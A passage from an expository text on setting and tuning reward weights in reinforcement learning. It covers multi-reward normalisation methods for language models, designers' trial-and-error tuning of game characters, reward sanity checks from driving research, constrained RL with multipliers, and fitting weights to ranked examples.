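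Conditioning also raised GDPO's AIME accuracy, from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent at a length weight of 1. Lowering the weight to 0.25 left accuracy unchanged while many more answers exceeded the limit, so the extra length brought no benefit on that test.

However, conditioning the length term on a correct answer gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers short. This probably explains why it exceeded the limit so much more often on AIME, where it got over 40 per cent of the answers wrong. A designer who wants all answers to be short needs a different term. In a fighting game, conditioning may be exactly what the designer wants, because a speed bonus given only for winning cannot teach a weak fighter to lose quickly, as a penalty for each second can.

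### Weights that change during training

If a term's influence changes as the agent learns, the weights can change too. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) dispute GDPO's assumption that each reward should have the same scale throughout training. Once the model has mastered a reward, the remaining differences in it are mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately enlarges them. In one of their examples, fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become scores of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement in the other reward.

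For each batch, SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) weights each reward in proportion to that reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the invented example, the coefficient is 7 for correctness and 1 for length, so correctness gets seven times the weight. The designer can multiply these automatic weights by fixed ones to prioritise particular rewards.

In He and colleagues' tool-calling tests, SAW raised the accuracy of both GRPO and GDPO by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. It added less than 3 per cent to each training step's time, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159 to 189 per cent. With the larger of their two models, plain GRPO scored 36.3 per cent and plain GDPO 35.6, whereas Liu and colleagues found that GDPO scored higher on an earlier version of the test. All the experiments used only two rewards.

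Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress differently. They compute a saturation s, which is how far the batch's average reward has risen from its minimum (0) towards its maximum (1), and set

new weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

Here γ (gamma) controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of a mastered reward; it is not the discount factor. At γ = 0 the method becomes GDPO. In the invented example, with equal starting weights and γ = 1, correctness at first has about twice the weight of length. If correctness later reaches 80 per cent and length 99 per cent, the ratio rises to 20. SAW's ratio would fall from 7 to 5 over the same period. The two methods therefore concentrate on the harder goal at different stages of training.

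Saturation-aware weighting gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths problems, but it produced more answers over the length limit in 10 of the 15. The share of overlong answers never exceeded 1.7 per cent. Each figure came from a single training run. Wang and colleagues also compared several methods over two or three runs each, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The methods included DVAO, which is variance-based (Jiang, Song and colleagues, *DVAO*, 2026).

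| Method | Average accuracy | Spread between runs | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.8% | – | 2,212 tokens |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 0.7 | 834 tokens |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 1.0 | 487 tokens |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 2.2 | 508 tokens |
| SAW | 47.4% | 1.7 | 855 tokens |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 2.1 | 856 tokens |

The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. Only saturation-aware weighting beat the untrained model on accuracy, but all the methods gave answers more than 60 per cent shorter than that model's. Saturation-aware weighting and SAW differ by 2.5 points, which is not much more than the spread between runs. The researchers also chose different values of γ for different tasks, so their method removes some of the work of tuning weights but adds another number to tune.

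Jiang and colleagues report much worse results for GDPO. When they used it to train Qwen3-4B, another language model, 97.8 per cent of the model's answers stayed within the length limit, but its average accuracy fell to 13.4 per cent, from 25.8 per cent before training. With DVAO, accuracy was 42.2 per cent and 99.9 per cent of answers stayed within the limit. A version with separate normalisation but no batch-wide step reached 38.8 per cent accuracy, so separate normalisation alone does not explain the drop. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the batch-wide step made training more stable.

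DVAO gives more influence to rewards with higher variance, the opposite of what GDPO does. It multiplies each normalised score by that reward's standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation. This leaves the total reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO, but divided by a different number. DVAO therefore ranks the answers within a group in the same order as GRPO and changes only the size of the update.

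*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the total reward and the designer's relative weights, but it replaces the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. A single large reward can dominate that standard deviation. In one of the paper's examples, the largest of three rewards accounts for 91.1 per cent of the variance of the total. CorrGRPO divides instead by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, which do not depend on the rewards' scale. Each group's update keeps the same direction, but some groups count for more than before.

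This restores some of the weights' influence. In a group where only length varies, the correlation-based number is 1 whatever the length weight is, so halving the weight halves the advantages, whereas under GRPO they would stay the same. In groups where both rewards vary, however, length dominates correctness as much as before.

Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards. CorrGRPO had the highest average score on four programming tests at every size. With the largest model, it scored 51.5 per cent, compared with 47.3 for GRPO and 48.9 for GDPO. But on the test closest to the training data, only 80.7 per cent of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5 per cent for GRPO. Hu and colleagues did not report how much these results varied between training runs.

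### Behaviours the agent never tries

Increasing a reward's weight has no effect if the agent never receives that reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for a related problem in GRPO. When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Separate normalisation and changing weights do not help, because they only rescale existing differences.

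Conditioned rewards can make this problem worse. In the invented example, only 1 per cent of answers are both short and correct. With a conditioned length reward, the 72 per cent of groups that contain no correct answer provide no signal about either goal. The designer may need easier questions or more answers per question before changing the weights has much effect.

A larger weight can even make an agent less likely to discover a good behaviour. Suppose a designer raises the penalty for damage so that a fighter will learn to block. The fighter may first learn to keep its distance, which also avoids damage, and then rarely be close enough to practise blocking.

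### Differences between training runs

Chance differences between training runs can also hide the effect of a weight or be mistaken for one. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the standard deviation between DVAO runs was 2.2 percentage points. If runs at each of two weights vary by that much, the difference between a single run at one weight and a single run at the other has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, even if the weight has no effect. With three runs at each weight, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.8 points.

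## Tuning weights by hand

Designers usually find reward weights by trial and error. They choose a set of weights, train an agent, watch it play, change the weights and train again. This can take weeks or months, and the final weights may work only with the learning algorithm and amount of training used during tuning.

### Training, watching and revising

Training takes most of the time in hand tuning. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who create characters for commercial games, six of them at industrial research labs that use machine learning. One designer needed days for each trial because the lab could run only one training session at a time. One engineer's game supplied five steps of experience a second, so an agent would have needed a couple of weeks to learn anything. Simple research games can run much faster than real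 time, but these commercial games could not, because they needed too much computing power and their physics went wrong at higher speeds.

In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) say that even a small change to the reward has traditionally meant training a new agent from scratch. They suggest training an agent on the task once and adding the style afterwards, so each trial takes much less training. But the right weights may then depend on the behaviour the agent started with. A fighter that has already learned to rush may need a larger health weight to become cautious than a new fighter would.

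Watching the agent takes time too. Three of the interviewees who used reinforcement learning found it hard to predict from training graphs how an agent would behave. One of them preferred to ask whether the agent was fun to play against, and regularly recorded its games, but someone had to watch the recordings. Watching ten 90-second bouts takes 15 minutes, so judging 75 agents on ten bouts each takes about 19 hours.

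The designer then has to decide which weight to change. If a fighter is too timid, the designer can raise the weight on damage dealt, lower the penalty for damage taken or add a time penalty. Each change may produce more attacks, but the side effects differ. A fighter with a smaller penalty for damage may become careless, while one with a time penalty may rush in before it has an opening.

Changing a weight in small steps is a poor strategy, because behaviour can stay the same over a wide range and then jump. If only one weight is in doubt, the designer can repeatedly halve the range instead. In the game with three fighting styles, w = 0.5 gives Rush and w = 1 gives Defensive. The designer tries 0.75, gets Defensive again, and next tries 0.625. After six trials, the designer knows the switching point to within 0.01. The method works because raising one weight never lowers that term's total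 at the optimum, so it needs agents that have trained close to their optimum.

### How the number of trials grows

Suppose a reward has six weights, and the designer wants to try five values of each. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Training three times per combination, to allow for chance differences, requires 46,875 runs. At 12 hours each, one after another, the runs would take about 64 years.

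Only the ratios between weights affect the optimal behaviour, so the designer can fix one weight and vary the other five. This leaves 9,375 runs, or about 13 years. Most designers will instead start from one set of weights and change one weight at a time. Trying four other values of each of the six weights takes 25 settings and 75 runs, or a little over five weeks. However, a weight that makes no difference at the starting point may matter a great deal once another weight has changed.

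Chance also misleads a designer who tries many settings and keeps the best. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and the score of a single training run varies with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The best of the 20 runs will score about 4 points above the true average, and the designer will probably credit the weights for the difference. The designer can get a fairer estimate by training several new agents at the winning setting and ignoring the original run.

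A designer could in principle run thousands of experiments, as Aytemiz and colleagues point out, but deadlines, computing budgets and fading motivation end the search much earlier.

### Styles that designers recognise on sight

A program can check each trial against a written target, such as a win rate of 60 per cent, but designers can rarely specify style this way. One designer told Jacob and colleagues in an interview that the most important test was whether the agent was fun. He or she didn't want to leave that judgement to professional testers, who might report unusual but desirable behaviour as a bug.

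Seven of the 17 interviewees stressed the designer's control over a character. The reinforcement-learning designer who described the training loop also found it too focused on a single task and wanted to explore a range of behaviours early in a project. Each new idea required a new task, training session and in-game test.

Some of this difficulty also arises without reinforcement learning. Interviewees who wrote rules for their characters by hand found it tedious to tune large sets of numbers, and one saw no immediate difference in behaviour after adjusting them. Another said it was a serious challenge to improve something qualitative by changing numbers in code. Reinforcement learning adds a delay of hours or days for training.

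In Microsoft Research's two-wall world, where the desired style was to keep a natural distance from the walls, even two weights were hard to tune. If the ratio of style reward to task reward was too low, nothing visible changed, and if it was too high, the agent moved to the point farthest from the walls and stayed there. Each attempt to find a ratio in between could take hours. Aytemiz and colleagues add that the ratio has no meaning to a designer, who cannot say what behaviour would look like if style counted twice as much as the task.

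Microsoft's researchers turned the style reward into a potential-based term to make the ratio matter less. They report that the agent then kept its task reward high and still showed the style. This is surprising, because a potential-based term does not change which policy is optimal. The explanation may be that, in their description, the agent receives its current style reward minus the previous one, without the discount factor needed for the rewards to cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99, one hundredth of the style reward remains at each step. If the code matched the description, the method had the same effect on the optimal behaviour as dividing the style weight by 100.

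The researchers also let the designer set a style without writing a formula for it. They showed the designer pairs of short clips, asked which was closer to the desired style, and trained a network to predict a style reward from the answers. The agent reached the desired behaviour after 50 comparisons. The researchers acted as the designer themselves, in a very simple world, and expected richer games and styles to need more comparisons.

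### Weights that suit only one algorithm

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and contacted the teams behind ten of them for details. Eight teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is just as common in other fields, although they base this on informal conversations.

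Their main objection is that the designer fits the reward to one set-up. The weights that look best after a day of training with one algorithm may not be best after a week, or with another algorithm. Designers are also likely to train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so they use the reward under conditions they never tested.

A designer might give a fighting agent a reward of 10 for winning a bout of at most three minutes. The first agents rarely get near the opponent, so the designer adds 0.01 for every step within striking distance. The next agent closes in, learns to attack and wins most bouts in about 30 seconds. At ten steps a second and without discounting, it earns up to 13 for such a win, 10 for winning and 3 for staying close. But an agent that stays close for the full three minutes without finishing the bout earns 18. The designer's agent may not have learned this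 yet, and a better algorithm or a longer training run could lead it to stay close without winning.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence of such overfitting in a controlled study that imitated expert practitioners' usual work. The experts also tended to judge how good each combination of state and action was relative to the others. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so sensible individual judgements can add up to a bad reward function. In the fighting example, a win is worth a thousand times as much as a step within striking distance, which seems generous, but the designer has overlooked that a full bout has 1,800 steps, so staying within striking distance throughout earns more than the win itself.

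Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune extra rewards that only help the agent learn, if they stay separate from the reward that defines the task. A designer may also change the task reward after watching an agent and realising that the goal was wrong. The second case is common with style, since designers may not know that a fighter should never turn its back until they see one do it. Trial and error becomes a problem when the designer changes the definition of good play merely because the current algorithm then scores better.

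### Checking the trade-offs before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before any training by writing down two outcomes, calculating the return for each, and checking whether the better outcome gets the higher return. This takes minutes, and the result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine published reward functions, and seven of them gave the crashing car the higher return.

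A second check asks how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the chance that a trip succeeds, and suppose that a failed trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre and subtracts C for a crash, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. Staying parked returns 0, a successful trip returns 10, and a crash halfway returns 5 − C. If C is less than 5, even a certain crash returns more than staying parked. For larger C, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10, where p is the probability of a successful trip. This ratio is the number of successful trips per crash. Multiplying it by 10 kilometres and adding the 5 driven before the crash gives C kilometres per crash. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every 101 kilometres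 on average therefore still earns more than a parked one. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 100,000.

By this test, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say should not have to meet the standards of real roads.)

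A very large crash penalty can make an agent that drives badly stay parked, so it gets no practice. Similarly, a large damage penalty can keep a fighting agent from learning to block. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The same arithmetic helps with style. The first example of a fighting reward had weights of 5 on the share of health left and 0.1 per second, so a tenth of the fighter's health is worth as much as five seconds (0.5). The designer can then ask whether a brisk but careful fighter should give up a tenth of its health to win five seconds sooner. That is easier to judge than whether the weight on health should be 5 or 7.

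Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations. A designer who trains with a discount factor should repeat the check with it, since a crash or a knockout at the end of a long episode may then have very little effect on the return. It also helps to look for terms that measure the same thing. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both penalise damage to the car, and neither weight alone shows the full penalty.

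After training, the designer can compare the return for a recorded episode that contains bad behaviour with the return for the same episode without it. If the first return is higher, the reward encourages the bad behaviour.

These checks require a complete specification, which few papers provide. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one gave the full reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Without the length of a time step, nobody can safely reuse the weights, because a per-step penalty has twice the effect when the agent acts twice as often.

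### Eleven people tune a lunar lander

A score that measures agreement with an expert's choices extends this check to many pairs of outcomes at once. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether such a score helps people choose weights. Eleven practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The reward's eight terms cover distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely.

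One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better flight in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs and had to find weights that matched the expert's choices. Whenever they changed a weight, they immediately saw the return of both flights in each pair. Six of the eleven also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a single number between −1 and 1. If there are no ties, it is

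(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

A reward that ranks 12 of 15 pairs as the expert did, and three the other way round, scores 0.6.

The participants did not train any agents while tuning. Afterwards, the researchers trained five agents with each person's final weights and recorded how often the agents landed with at least one leg on the pad.

| Saw the coefficient | Times weights changed | Final coefficient | Landed on the pad |
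|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| Yes | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |

Agents using weights from people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for those using weights from people who did not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups are tiny. The 20 per cent comes entirely from one participant, and one more success in that group would have doubled it. People who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

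A low coefficient was a reliable warning, since all three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely. Coefficients in the middle of the range were poor predictors of success. Weights with a coefficient of 0.62 produced perfect landings, while weights with 0.68 produced none. Agreement about a set of recorded flights doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the best policy under the reward may do something that appears in none of the recordings.

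Some participants made obvious mistakes. Two chose a positive weight on the change in distance, which rewards moving away from the pad, and their agents never landed on the pad. Another gave 20 points for crashing, though they gave 100 for landing safely.

Two other participants chose almost the same weights and got opposite results. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, −1 for distance and 1 for leg contact. The first also subtracted 0.1 for each step of engine use and gave more weight to tilt, and the agents never landed on the pad. The second did not penalise engine use, and the agents landed on the pad every time. The engine penalty probably caused the difference. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, a safe landing that fires the main engine for 200 steps returns 10 − 20 = −10, the same as an immediate crash with the engines off. This looks like the mistake Booth and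 colleagues describe, in which a penalty that is trivial at each step becomes large over an episode.

### Learning the weights from the same comparisons

Since people still needed dozens of attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. It cannot easily maximise the coefficient itself, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every ranking as it was, so the program has no indication of which way to go. They therefore used a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

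y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two flights, and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 if the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. The usual alternative, cross-entropy, penalises a wrong ranking more heavily as the gap between the returns grows, so one mislabelled pair can cancel the influence of several correct ones. With tanh the penalty levels off, so pairs that the program cannot fit have little influence.

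In Lunar Lander, the program learned from all 148 comparisons. Agents trained with its weights landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. The 70 per cent rate was about the same as that achieved by the people who saw the coefficient. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's built-in reward landed on the pad every time.

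The researchers then tried to produce aggressive and timid drivers in Gran Turismo 7. They generated 79 races with a style-conditioned agent, ranked similar races from most aggressive to most timid, and turned the rankings into 118 comparisons. The program learned only two weights, one on overtaking and one on the penalty for collisions, which are both 0.5 in the standard reward. For the aggressive driver, it set the overtaking weight to 2.7 and the collision weight to almost zero. For the timid driver, it set the overtaking weight to 0 and the collision weight to 2.4.

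The aggressive drivers tried to overtake more often than the timid ones, finished in better positions, hit more cars and left the track more often. Compared with drivers trained on the standard reward, however, they mainly drove more roughly, and did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish significantly higher. For each reward, the researchers selected the trained drivers that showed the intended style most strongly, so a typical training run would probably produce a weaker style.

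### When the exact weights matter little

Other evidence suggests that tuning does not have to be so delicate. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and, in some versions, a penalty for effort. A training run could take 12 to 72 hours.

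Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 per cent, and the distance weight hardly mattered between 0.1 and 10. However, a bonus weight of 0.25 mostly produced an arm that approached the buttons without pressing them. Very large bonuses also slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

The results were more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. Selder and colleagues tried four ways of measuring effort, and with three of them a weight above 10 prevented the arm from completing the task. Adding the penalty also made the distance weight important. With some measures of effort, a small distance weight that had worked without the penalty left the arm outstretched or bent short of the button. A designer who varied the distance weight only before adding the penalty would have missed this.

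The difference probably comes from whether the terms conflict. The distance penalty and the bonus both encourage moving to the right button, so their proportions matter little once the bonus is large enough. The effort term conflicts with them because it encourages staying still. The results from Lunar Lander fit this explanation. In the four sets of weights that landed at least 99 per cent of the time, the reward for a safe landing ranged from half to 100 times the size of the weight on distance, a term that does not conflict with it. But in all four, the penalty for each step of engine use was no more than about a thousandth of the reward for landing.

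How often the agent can earn a reward term also matters when choosing its weight. In the button task, the agent earned the bonus once per trial. In a tracking task, it earned the bonus at every step the finger stayed inside a moving target. Weights between 0.125 and 1 worked well for tracking, but a weight of 8 made the arm less accurate.

Success rates can also miss differences in style. With some versions of the distance penalty, the arm succeeded almost every time, even though it pressed the red button with the wrong part of the finger and often needed several attempts. These flaws don't matter to a designer who only wants the buttons pressed, but one who wants the arm to move like a person's would find the reward more sensitive than the success rates suggest. Style rewards for game characters often conflict with winning too, so they are likely to behave more like the effort penalty than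 the button bonus.

Selder and colleagues recommend starting with the distance penalty and the bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movement is unstable, for instance because the arm trembles. They tested this advice on a typing task, where the first reward they tried cut the error rate to 10 per cent or less within 2 million training steps. An earlier method needed 5 million steps and two-stage training. Their tasks were simple arm movements with an obvious goal, and they caution that tasks with room for strategy or creativity may need other methods.

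Conflicting reward terms often define the style, so the designer can't leave them out but can add them one at a time. Each addition then leaves only one new weight to tune, and repeatedly halving its range finds a single switching point in about eight trials. Six weights therefore take about 48 settings instead of 15,625. The designer has to recheck the earlier weights after each addition, because a new term can change their effects.

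## Setting a target behaviour and letting the weights follow

Even 48 settings are a lot to try when training an agent for each one takes days. A designer often knows what the agent should do, for instance that a fighter should rarely be in danger, but not which weights will produce that behaviour. With several methods, the designer describes the behaviour or gives examples of it, and a program works out the weights. These methods need different input from the designer, and Roy concludes in his thesis that no single way of specifying rewards suits every application.

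### Limits and multipliers

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one reward while keeping other quantities within limits. A designer might want a fighter that wins as often as possible but is in danger at most 5 per cent of the time, where danger means standing within the opponent's reach with little health left. The usual method gives each limit a multiplier, written λ (lambda). At each step the agent receives

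R − λ × (1 if it is in danger, 0 if not)

After some training, the program measures the share of steps the agent spends in danger and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured share − limit))

The designer chooses the step size η (eta). The multiplier λ rises while the agent breaks the limit, falls while the agent stays within it, and never drops below zero. Suppose η is 2 and λ starts at 0.

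| Step | λ in training | Time in danger | Update | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12% | 0.30 + 2 × (0.12 − 0.05) | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 4% | 0.44 + 2 × (0.04 − 0.05) | 0.42 |

The designer limits the fighter to spending 5 per cent of its time in danger, and the program finds λ. If training goes well, λ settles at a value that keeps the fighter at about that limit, in this case 0.42, or at zero if the fighter would have stayed within the limit anyway. The program multiplies a separately computed term by λ and subtracts the result from the reward, so λ is an ordinary reward weight with a minus sign in front.

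This does not get around the limits of weighted sums. In the game with three fighting styles, suppose the designer asks for the highest win rate with at least 0.45 of health kept. Mixed is the best of the three fixed styles for this target, but neither a fixed weight nor the multiplier method can select it. Below λ = 0.67 the best policy is Rush, which breaks the health limit, so λ rises. Above 0.67 the best policy is Defensive, which keeps more health than required, so λ falls. A perfectly trained agent would therefore keep switching between Rush and Defensive.

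The optimum is to choose at random before each bout, playing Defensive 42 per cent of the time and Rush otherwise. This meets the limit exactly and wins 63 per cent of bouts, compared with 60 per cent for Mixed. A neural network changes gradually during training, so it may settle on something in between, but this isn't guaranteed.

The final multiplier measures how fast the best achievable win rate rises as the limit is loosened. At λ = 0.67, lowering the required health by 0.03 would raise that win rate by 0.02. A designer who finds that a style limit reduces the win rate more than expected can loosen it.

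### A marker, lava and an energy bar

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with hand-set weights. The agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum level 99 per cent of the time.

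The first experiments used ordinary penalties, with seven values for each weight. When looking at the marker was the only requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of these agents also performed well on the task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. More closely spaced weights or longer training might have produced a good combination, since each agent trained for only 3 million steps, but few designers would run even 343 experiments.

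For the constrained version, Roy and colleagues wrote every requirement as an event that either happens or doesn't at each step. The average over many steps is then the share of steps on which the event occurs, so a sensible limit is always between 0 and 1. With other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what values the cost usually takes.

The limit applies only to the average, though. If episodes are equally long, an agent can meet a limit of 1 per cent by spending a tenth of its time in lava in one episode out of ten and none in the others. A designer who wants the agent to look careful in every episode needs to limit a different event, such as "entered lava at any point in this episode".

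When Roy and colleagues imposed one requirement at a time, the agent met it and still reached the goal. They found two ways the method fails.

The first is a requirement that the agent cannot meet. To simulate this, the researchers told the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. Its multiplier grew without end, the network's estimates of future returns diverged, and performance collapsed. It did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The same could happen with a feasible requirement that takes a long time to discover. Their remedy is to make the multipliers and the weight on the task add up to 1:

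λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The program now adjusts the z values, while a₀ is a constant that determines the share left for the task. This keeps the updates to a manageable size, but the agent still can't meet an impossible requirement. With one requirement and a₀ = 0, a z of 5 gives the requirement 99.3 per cent of the weight and the task 0.7 per cent.

The second failure came when they imposed five requirements at once, adding a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground. The agent met all five but made no progress towards the goal. A motionless agent breaks few rules, and any early attempt to reach the goal is likely to break some. The normalisation also contributes, because if all five z values are 2 and a₀ is 0, the task has less than 3 per cent of the total weight.

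The solution was to also require the agent to reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. The multiplier for this requirement rose as long as the agent fell short. In the best version, called a bootstrap constraint, this multiplier also became the weight on the ordinary task reward whenever it was larger than the task's own weight. The ordinary reward included small amounts for progress towards the goal, so the agent learned sooner than it would have from successes alone. Agents trained this way for 10 million steps reached the goal and met all five requirements. The method also worked with four requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven terrain, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80 per cent.

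For a fighting game, this means setting a minimum win rate alongside the limits on style. "Win at least 60 per cent of bouts and spend at most 5 per cent of the time in danger" is easier to discuss in a design meeting than a ratio of task reward to style reward. The designer still has to pick targets that can be met together, and the program does not check this in advance. If a multiplier keeps climbing, the targets may be incompatible.

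Researchers have also applied constraints to language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several of these methods, along with Roy and colleagues. Under plain GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a multiplier, just as it can cancel a hand-set weight.

### Playing like a given kind of player

A constrained agent has one set of limits and so one style. A designer can cover many styles with one network by giving the agent a target behaviour as input, much as a weight-conditioned agent receives its weights. Ubisoft's CARMI (Configurable Agent with Relative Metrics as Input) works this way in a version of the turn-based shooter from the CARI experiments. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues built CARMI to test new levels before people play them.

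Its targets are five statistics, each counted per turn: shots, stabs, shots fired with a damage boost, healing and use of the shield. The target for each statistic is relative to how people played the same level:

z = (agent's value − players' average) / (players' standard deviation)

Suppose players average 2 shots per turn on one level, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target of z = 1 then means 2.5 shots per turn. On a level where they average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same target means 1.5. A target of −1.96 means shooting less than 97.5 per cent of players, if the players' values follow a normal distribution.

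An absolute target would defeat the purpose of the test. If the designer asks for two shots per turn on a new level and the agent complies, the designer learns only that two shots per turn is possible. With a relative target, the agent has to apply what it learned about a kind of player, so the number of shots it fires on the new level is a prediction of how many that kind of player would fire.

At each step, the agent's reward is the reduction in its distance from the target, and at the end of the game it loses the distance that remains. If d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end, the rewards add up to

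(d₀ − d_T) − d_T = d₀ − 2d_T

An agent that starts 3 units away and ends 0.5 away earns 2 in total. The designer has no weights to tune, but the formula contains implicit ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes missing the healing target by one standard deviation count as much as missing the shooting target by one, whether or not a designer would agree.

The data came from 25 people who each played the same levels. The researchers used seven levels for training, which gave 175 data points, and kept two for testing. They sorted the players into three groups by style and had CARMI imitate each group. The table shows the percentage of games won.

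| | Players, training levels | Players, new levels | CARMI, training levels | CARMI, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75 | 100 | 52 | 75 |
| Group 2 | 95 | 100 | 77 | 80 |
| Group 3 | 87 | 75 | 67 | 52 |
| All players | 88 | 95 | 68 | 74 |

CARMI won less often than people did, but its win rates moved in the same direction as theirs in all three groups. A designer relying on it would have concluded, correctly, that the new levels were easier for most players and harder for the third group. An agent rewarded only for winning won 33 per cent of its games on both sets of levels, so a designer using it would have seen no change. Surprisingly, it also won far less often than CARMI, which received no reward for winning. A reward that arrives only at the end of a game probably gave it too little to learn from.

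However, the result for the third group is weak evidence. On the new levels, the margin of error was 25 percentage points for the players and 20 for CARMI, so both drops could be due to chance. CARMI's averages carried over to the new levels better than its combinations of the five statistics did. Those combinations were clearly closer to the players' than CARI's were on the training levels, but no closer on the new ones.

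The method also guarantees nothing about aspects of play that the statistics do not measure. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues claim that CARMI's statistics resemble those of players, but they do not claim the same of its moves. They warn that in a long strategy game, an agent could gather the right amount of resources in a way no person would.

### Fitting weights to ranked answers

Designers can often rank examples more easily than they can name a target number. The smooth version of the trajectory alignment coefficient uses rankings of recorded flights to choose weights. OpenAI had earlier done something similar for a language model's refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that declines dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing the user, but still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

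They split this style into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A second language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, φ₁ to φₙ, are the reward terms, and the program adds their weighted sum to the score from an existing reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people find helpful:

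total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The written rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. For every pair in which one answer should rank above the other, the program computes

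loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

and chooses the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

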